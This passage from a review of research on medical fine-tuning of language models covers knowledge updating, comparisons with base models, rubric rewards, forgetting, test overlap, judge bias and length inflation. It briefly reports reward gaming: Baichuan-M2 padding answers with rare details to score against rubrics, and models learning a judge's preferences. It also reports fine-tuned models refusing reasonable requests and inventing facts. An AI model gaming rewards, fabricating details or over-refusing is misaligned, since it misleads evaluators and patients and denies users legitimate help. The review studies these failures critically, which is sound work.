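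Adding updated examples can help. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched current US cancer guidelines for recommendations that Qwen3-4B rejected. They turned these into 2,530 patient cases and presented them in four question formats. In the most effective format, several similar patients shared one list of possible answers, and the model had to match each patient to the right one. Accuracy on a new test of cancer staging rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with this format, while the other formats reached 61.5% to 62.7%.

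Updated knowledge may not explain all of that gain. Accuracy also rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on a separate set of liver cancer questions, for which the guidance had not changed. The training evidently taught the model something more general about cancer or about answering such questions.

The same model's score on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, although it had improved at staging lung cancer. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to an outdated answer key, which would mark answers based on the new guidance as wrong. This can happen, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% and 85.1% on the same questions, which complicates the explanation. Those two models may have retained the old guidance well, or the small model may have lost some ability that the staging test doesn't measure. A physician would need to regrade the disputed answers to settle this.

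Instead of changing the dataset, developers could show the model the current guideline when it answers. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with 1,709 revised recommendations. They gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and GPT-5 graded the answers.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
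| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Many of the incomplete answers omitted only a minor detail, and Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in just 5.9% of its answers. But in a sample that two clinicians reviewed, 61 of the 144 incomplete answers were clinically incorrect. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% of answers but did not significantly increase the share that fully applied the change.

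Either approach requires a record of what changed. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) stores each old recommendation with its replacement, quoting both and summarizing the difference. The change in methadone conversions described earlier would fit this format.

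## How much clinical training data improves a model

Most of the experiments described so far compare one medical dataset with another. A developer deciding whether to train at all needs to know how a medical model compares with the general model it started from. Few early papers made that comparison fairly, and when researchers did so in 2024, most of the reported gains disappeared.

### Medical models and their starting points

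Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the versions of Llama or Mistral they were built from. A model's score can depend on small details of the prompt, so the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant.

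| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam-style questions, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style questions, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The last row shows the worst result but covers only 30 comparisons. Many of the losses were also formatting failures. When the models could reply only with a valid answer letter, losses in the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, while wins rose only to 16.9%.

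Jeong and colleagues then showed how easily earlier papers could have found large gains. They repeated the analysis, but chose the prompt to suit the medical model alone and treated any difference in accuracy as real, both of which are common shortcuts. The share of wins in the first row rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Even small differences between prompts could matter. On one exam subject, the best layouts for the medical model Clinical Camel and for its starting model differed mainly in the punctuation around "Question" and "Answer". None of the papers that introduced the medical models had tested for statistical significance, and the developers of OpenBioLLM, Clinical Camel and BioMedGPT had not compared them with their starting models.

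In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) tested medical models on questions that were probably not in their training data, including 487 case challenges from two medical journals. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 74.1% and its starting model 74.6%. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% and its starting model 64.3%. On the other journal's cases, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 17.9%, below the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. Dorfner and colleagues did not choose the best prompt for each model, which may have disadvantaged some of the medical ones.

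One medical model, Med42, beat its starting point in both papers. Its developers trained Llama 2 on exam questions, flash cards and general conversations. Without worked examples, it won 75% of its comparisons on clinical notes and lost none. It also beat the chat version of Llama 2 on the *New England Journal* cases, by 56.5% to 43.5%. But a later Med42 of the same size, built on the stronger Llama 3, won only 12.5% of the same note comparisons and lost 25%. Llama 3 could apparently already do most of what the medical data had added to Llama 2.

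Several of the other models had extra pretraining on medical text but no training on instruction data, so the negative results are stronger evidence against extra pretraining than against instruction datasets.

### Newer models

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples, with answers written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The exam column gives the change in percentage points. The last column adjusts for the fine-tuned models' longer answers.

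| Starting model | Exam questions | HealthBench, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-70B | +5.28 | Better |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.92 | Better |
| Apertus-8B | +3.32 | Better |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.58 (not significant) | Worse |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.17 (not significant) | Worse |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.15 (not significant) | Better |

Gemma, a strong model from Google, gained almost nothing on exam questions, as the Med42 results would suggest. But the two EuroLLM models also gained almost nothing, so a strong starting point can't be the whole explanation.

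Other data can still improve Gemma. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks by how often each one beat the others. On benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's medical version, MedGemma-27B, had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma-3-27B. Google has not released MedGemma's training data, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference. The evidence for another medical model, AntAngelMed, is less clear because the paper reports two sets of win rates. The text gives 0.552 for AntAngelMed and 0.517 for its starting model, but a table gives 0.489 and 0.487.

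Fine-tuning can still raise exam scores. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reported that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average on a group of standard medical tests from 74.7% to 81.0%. Most of those tests come with training questions in the same style, so gains are easier to get on them than on unfamiliar cases.

Small medical models do well on narrow, repetitive tasks. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) describes models that assign diagnosis codes to patients' accounts of their illness. Two medical models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, beat the best general commercial model on every measure, and most of their advantage was on rarer diagnoses. The comparison was with other companies' models, so it shows the small models are useful and cheap, but not how much their training data improved them.

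### Knowledge, format and reasoning

A higher score can come from new medical knowledge, better reasoning, replies in the expected format or a different conversational style. The best evidence on knowledge comes from another experiment by Jeong and colleagues, who fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same questions. This trained both on the format, so any remaining difference should mostly reflect what the medical model had learned from its earlier training. On exam questions, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher. On clinical notes, 91% of comparisons showed no clear difference.

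Preference training may add even less knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a very small model, with about 0.1 billion parameters. DPO made the model much more confident, increasing the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers fivefold, but raised its accuracy on one set of exam questions only from 33.9% to 34.9%. A larger model, with more knowledge to draw on, might respond differently.

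Learning a task's format can raise scores far more. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 200,000 medical instructions. One task was to decide whether a statement about a patient follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 2 scored 37.2% before training, barely better than guessing among three answers, and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 89.5% afterwards. The training set contained about 11,000 examples of this exact task, so the model had learned what the task required, and the 52-point gain is unlikely to have come entirely from new medical knowledge. BioClinicalBERT, an older and much smaller medical model, scored 82.4%.

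A medical model's gains can also come from better reasoning rather than medical skill. Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model with 32 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.552 on Warner and colleagues' checkable benchmarks, compared with 0.500 for its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. But M2 reasons at length before answering, unlike its starting model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size that also reasons, reached 0.559 without specialising in medicine. The brain-scan experiment described earlier is closer to a controlled test, and adding reasoning to its training examples improved results by about 11 points.

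Baichuan-M2 still outscored Qwen3-30B-A3B on open-ended tasks, 0.476 to 0.413. The difference between the two kinds of test is clearer for Baichuan-M2's successor, Baichuan-M3, which was built from a model that could already reason.

| Win rate | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (starting model) | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | 0.568 |

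Medical training improved the model's answers to open-ended questions but not its exam performance. This may be the most realistic gain to expect when the starting model is already strong.

### Training on rubrics

Both Baichuan models learned from rubrics through reinforcement learning. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a simulated patient based on de-identified records and a second model that writes a rubric for each case. Medical experts selected and weighted an initial set of criteria, which language models then expanded. GPT-4.1 compared the generated rubrics with the experts' on 100 cases and rated them 92.7% consistent. However, it counted two criteria as consistent if they covered the same aspect of an answer. For the potassium question, "call the prescriber today" and "call the prescriber this month" could match, because both concern urgency.

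M2 scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard, which its developers say only GPT-5 had done before. But according to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), once M2 satisfied the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details for small extra gains, which raised the risk of invented facts. For M3, the team therefore added a fact check to the reward. One model splits each answer into separate claims, and another searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. To save time, the system reuses verdicts on claims with similar meanings. This can confuse two doses of the same drug, so the team added a step to limit the effect of these errors. M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, but it also started from a much larger model than M2, so the two scores don't show how much the fact check helped.

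Rubrics encourage extra detail. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined custom medical rubrics in which 90.2% of criteria reward including something in the answer and only 8.6% reward leaving something out. In HealthBench, the figures are 76.1% and 22.5%.

Gunjal and colleagues came closest to isolating what rubrics add. With their set of 20,000 medical prompts, they report a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, which would be a rise from 20 points to about 26, for example. The baseline was a copy of the model trained with a simpler reward, in which a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, rather than the untrained model.

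Their smaller experiment, the one on HealthBench prompts described earlier, also compared several rewards, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
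| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest scores, so much of the apparent benefit of rubrics can come from having a good answer to compare with. In a related test, removing the criteria about pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. This is worrying in medicine, where the pitfalls include the most dangerous mistakes. Either the generated criteria were too vague to help, as Gunjal and colleagues suggest, or the test gives too little weight to the harm those criteria describe.

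The training also resembled the test, since GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both, and the model could raise its score by learning which kinds of answers GPT-4o-mini favors. The smaller experiment also took its prompts from HealthBench, as Lan and colleagues did. The Baichuan and ClinAlign teams built their own training rubrics, which makes their HealthBench gains more convincing. But those rubrics, like HealthBench's, are lists of yes-or-no criteria, and a model can learn to write answers that score well on such lists in general.

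### Forgetting and invention

Medical training can make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores fell by 17.6 to 31.4 points for four of the six models. A hospital would struggle to use a model that doesn't follow instructions like "list only the drugs" or "answer in two sentences". Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models failed to follow formatting instructions more often than general ones, and wrote a less strict marking program partly for that reason.

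The choice of teacher model, which writes the training answers, affects how much a model forgets. With Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher instead of gpt-oss-120b, Apertus-70B scored 6.8 points higher on IFEval, but its exam average was 1.9 points lower. Developers can also mix general examples into the medical data. *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani et al., 2025) describes Aloe, a model whose developers used one general example for every eight medical ones.

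There is less evidence about how fine-tuning affects safety. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave well outside that task. In their comparisons, a judge model most often rated the original and fine-tuned answers equally safe. But clinicians agreed poorly on which of two answers was safer (kappa was 0.31), so this test could miss a real decline. Fine-tuning can also make models too cautious. In the drug-request experiment described earlier, a few hundred examples taught models to refuse some reasonable requests.

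Fine-tuning may also encourage a model to make up details. If the recorded answers contain many facts that the model never learned, training still pushes it to state them, and it could start giving unsupported details in other answers too.

The results from Dorfner and colleagues are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it. In one of their tests, models were asked about information missing from fictional patient records. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9% and its starting model scored 91.7%, although the two were within about two points of each other when the records contained the information. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't check whether unfamiliar facts caused the drop. Medical training doesn't always have this effect, since another medical model, JSL-MedMNX-7B, did better than its starting model on the same test.

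### Small datasets and large ones

Few medical studies change only the amount of data. Rohanian and colleagues came close when they added about 150,000 question-and-answer examples to their training set. Scores fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points on all five tests of finding medical terms in text. But the added examples were of a different kind, and the share of structured tasks like those in the tests fell from about half of the training set to just over a quarter, so the experiment shows the harm of diluting useful examples rather than of having too many.

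Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed one part of their dataset at a time. Removing about 195,000 examples from existing medical question sets clearly lowered scores. Removing 130,000 questions based on clinical guidelines made no clear difference, even though the researchers consider guidelines their best source of medical knowledge. However, the existing question sets include training questions from three of the four exam collections used as tests, so the result may reflect practice for those exams more than the medical value of each source.

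The dataset also contained errors. A clinician rejected ten of 60 items from an earlier version, and the researchers then changed the process to prevent such errors. Two judge models still flagged about one in ten items in the final version. The true error rate could be higher, because the judge models found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four fabrications that the clinician had caught. Several models still improved, so a dataset with errors can raise average scores.

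Gunjal and colleagues' tests show how much data quality can matter when the amount of data is similar. Giving o3-mini a reference answer before it wrote each rubric raised the trained model's score from 32.4% to 35.9%. This 3.5-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst scores obtained when six models wrote rubrics without a reference answer.

In the TIMER experiment, relevance also mattered more than size, but ClinAlign's scores kept rising as the researchers added questions, so more data does help when it is relevant. A developer with a limited budget should probably decide what the model will be used for, collect a few thousand examples of that use, and add more only while scores on a separate test keep improving.

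### Test overlap and judges

Before training, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues searched their data for text that also appeared in the tests. They removed only 0.7% of the examples (4,197 of 600,361), but these included 1,000 test questions from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts that has only 1,000 expert-labelled items. Without this filtering, a model could have been trained on all of them.

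Searching medical training data for text that matches test questions misses paraphrased and translated versions. It also misses any test questions in the data used earlier to train the general model. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that the general model Llama-2-Chat-7B reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from 3.8% of MedQA items, the same share as Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama 2. Llama-2-Chat-7B reproduced 50 consecutive tokens from only 0.1% of items, so many of the shorter matches may be stock exam phrases. PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model whose training included MedQA, reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from 18.2% of items and 50 from 4.4%.

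The choice of judge can change the conclusion altogether. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three models compare answers from EuroLLM-9B before and after medical training.

| Judge | Win rate of the fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 70.7% |

The same training was a failure, made no difference or was a clear success, depending on the judge. The most favourable judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, uses the same chat format as gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote the training answers. A shared style could explain the favourable result, though the experiment doesn't prove it. AlpaCare's lead similarly halved under a judge from another company. All three judges found that training improved Apertus-70B, so that result is much more reliable.

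Length inflates scores too. Apertus-70B's HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3% after training. The researchers then applied a standard correction, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000:

```
before training: 39.4 − 3.7 = 35.7   (about 3,300 characters per answer)
after training:  49.3 − 9.0 = 40.3   (about 5,100 characters per answer)
```

Correcting for response length shrank the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. For Gemma-3-27B and EuroLLM-22B, it turned a gain into a loss. Some of the extra text may be useful to a patient, so the corrected figures could be too low. But without the correction, a developer can easily make a medical model appear better by making it write more.

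### Evidence from patients

These comparisons all rest on test scores or on preferences between written answers, and none measured patient outcomes. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used clinicians' blinded preferences to check their judge models, but those clinicians had not compared answers from the new models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in daily practice.

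Some of the models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained improved by 20 to 25 points on HealthBench's emergency referral questions, a gain that could matter a great deal. A trial would still have to show that patients who read these models' answers get to hospital sooner, and that fewer people go unnecessarily.
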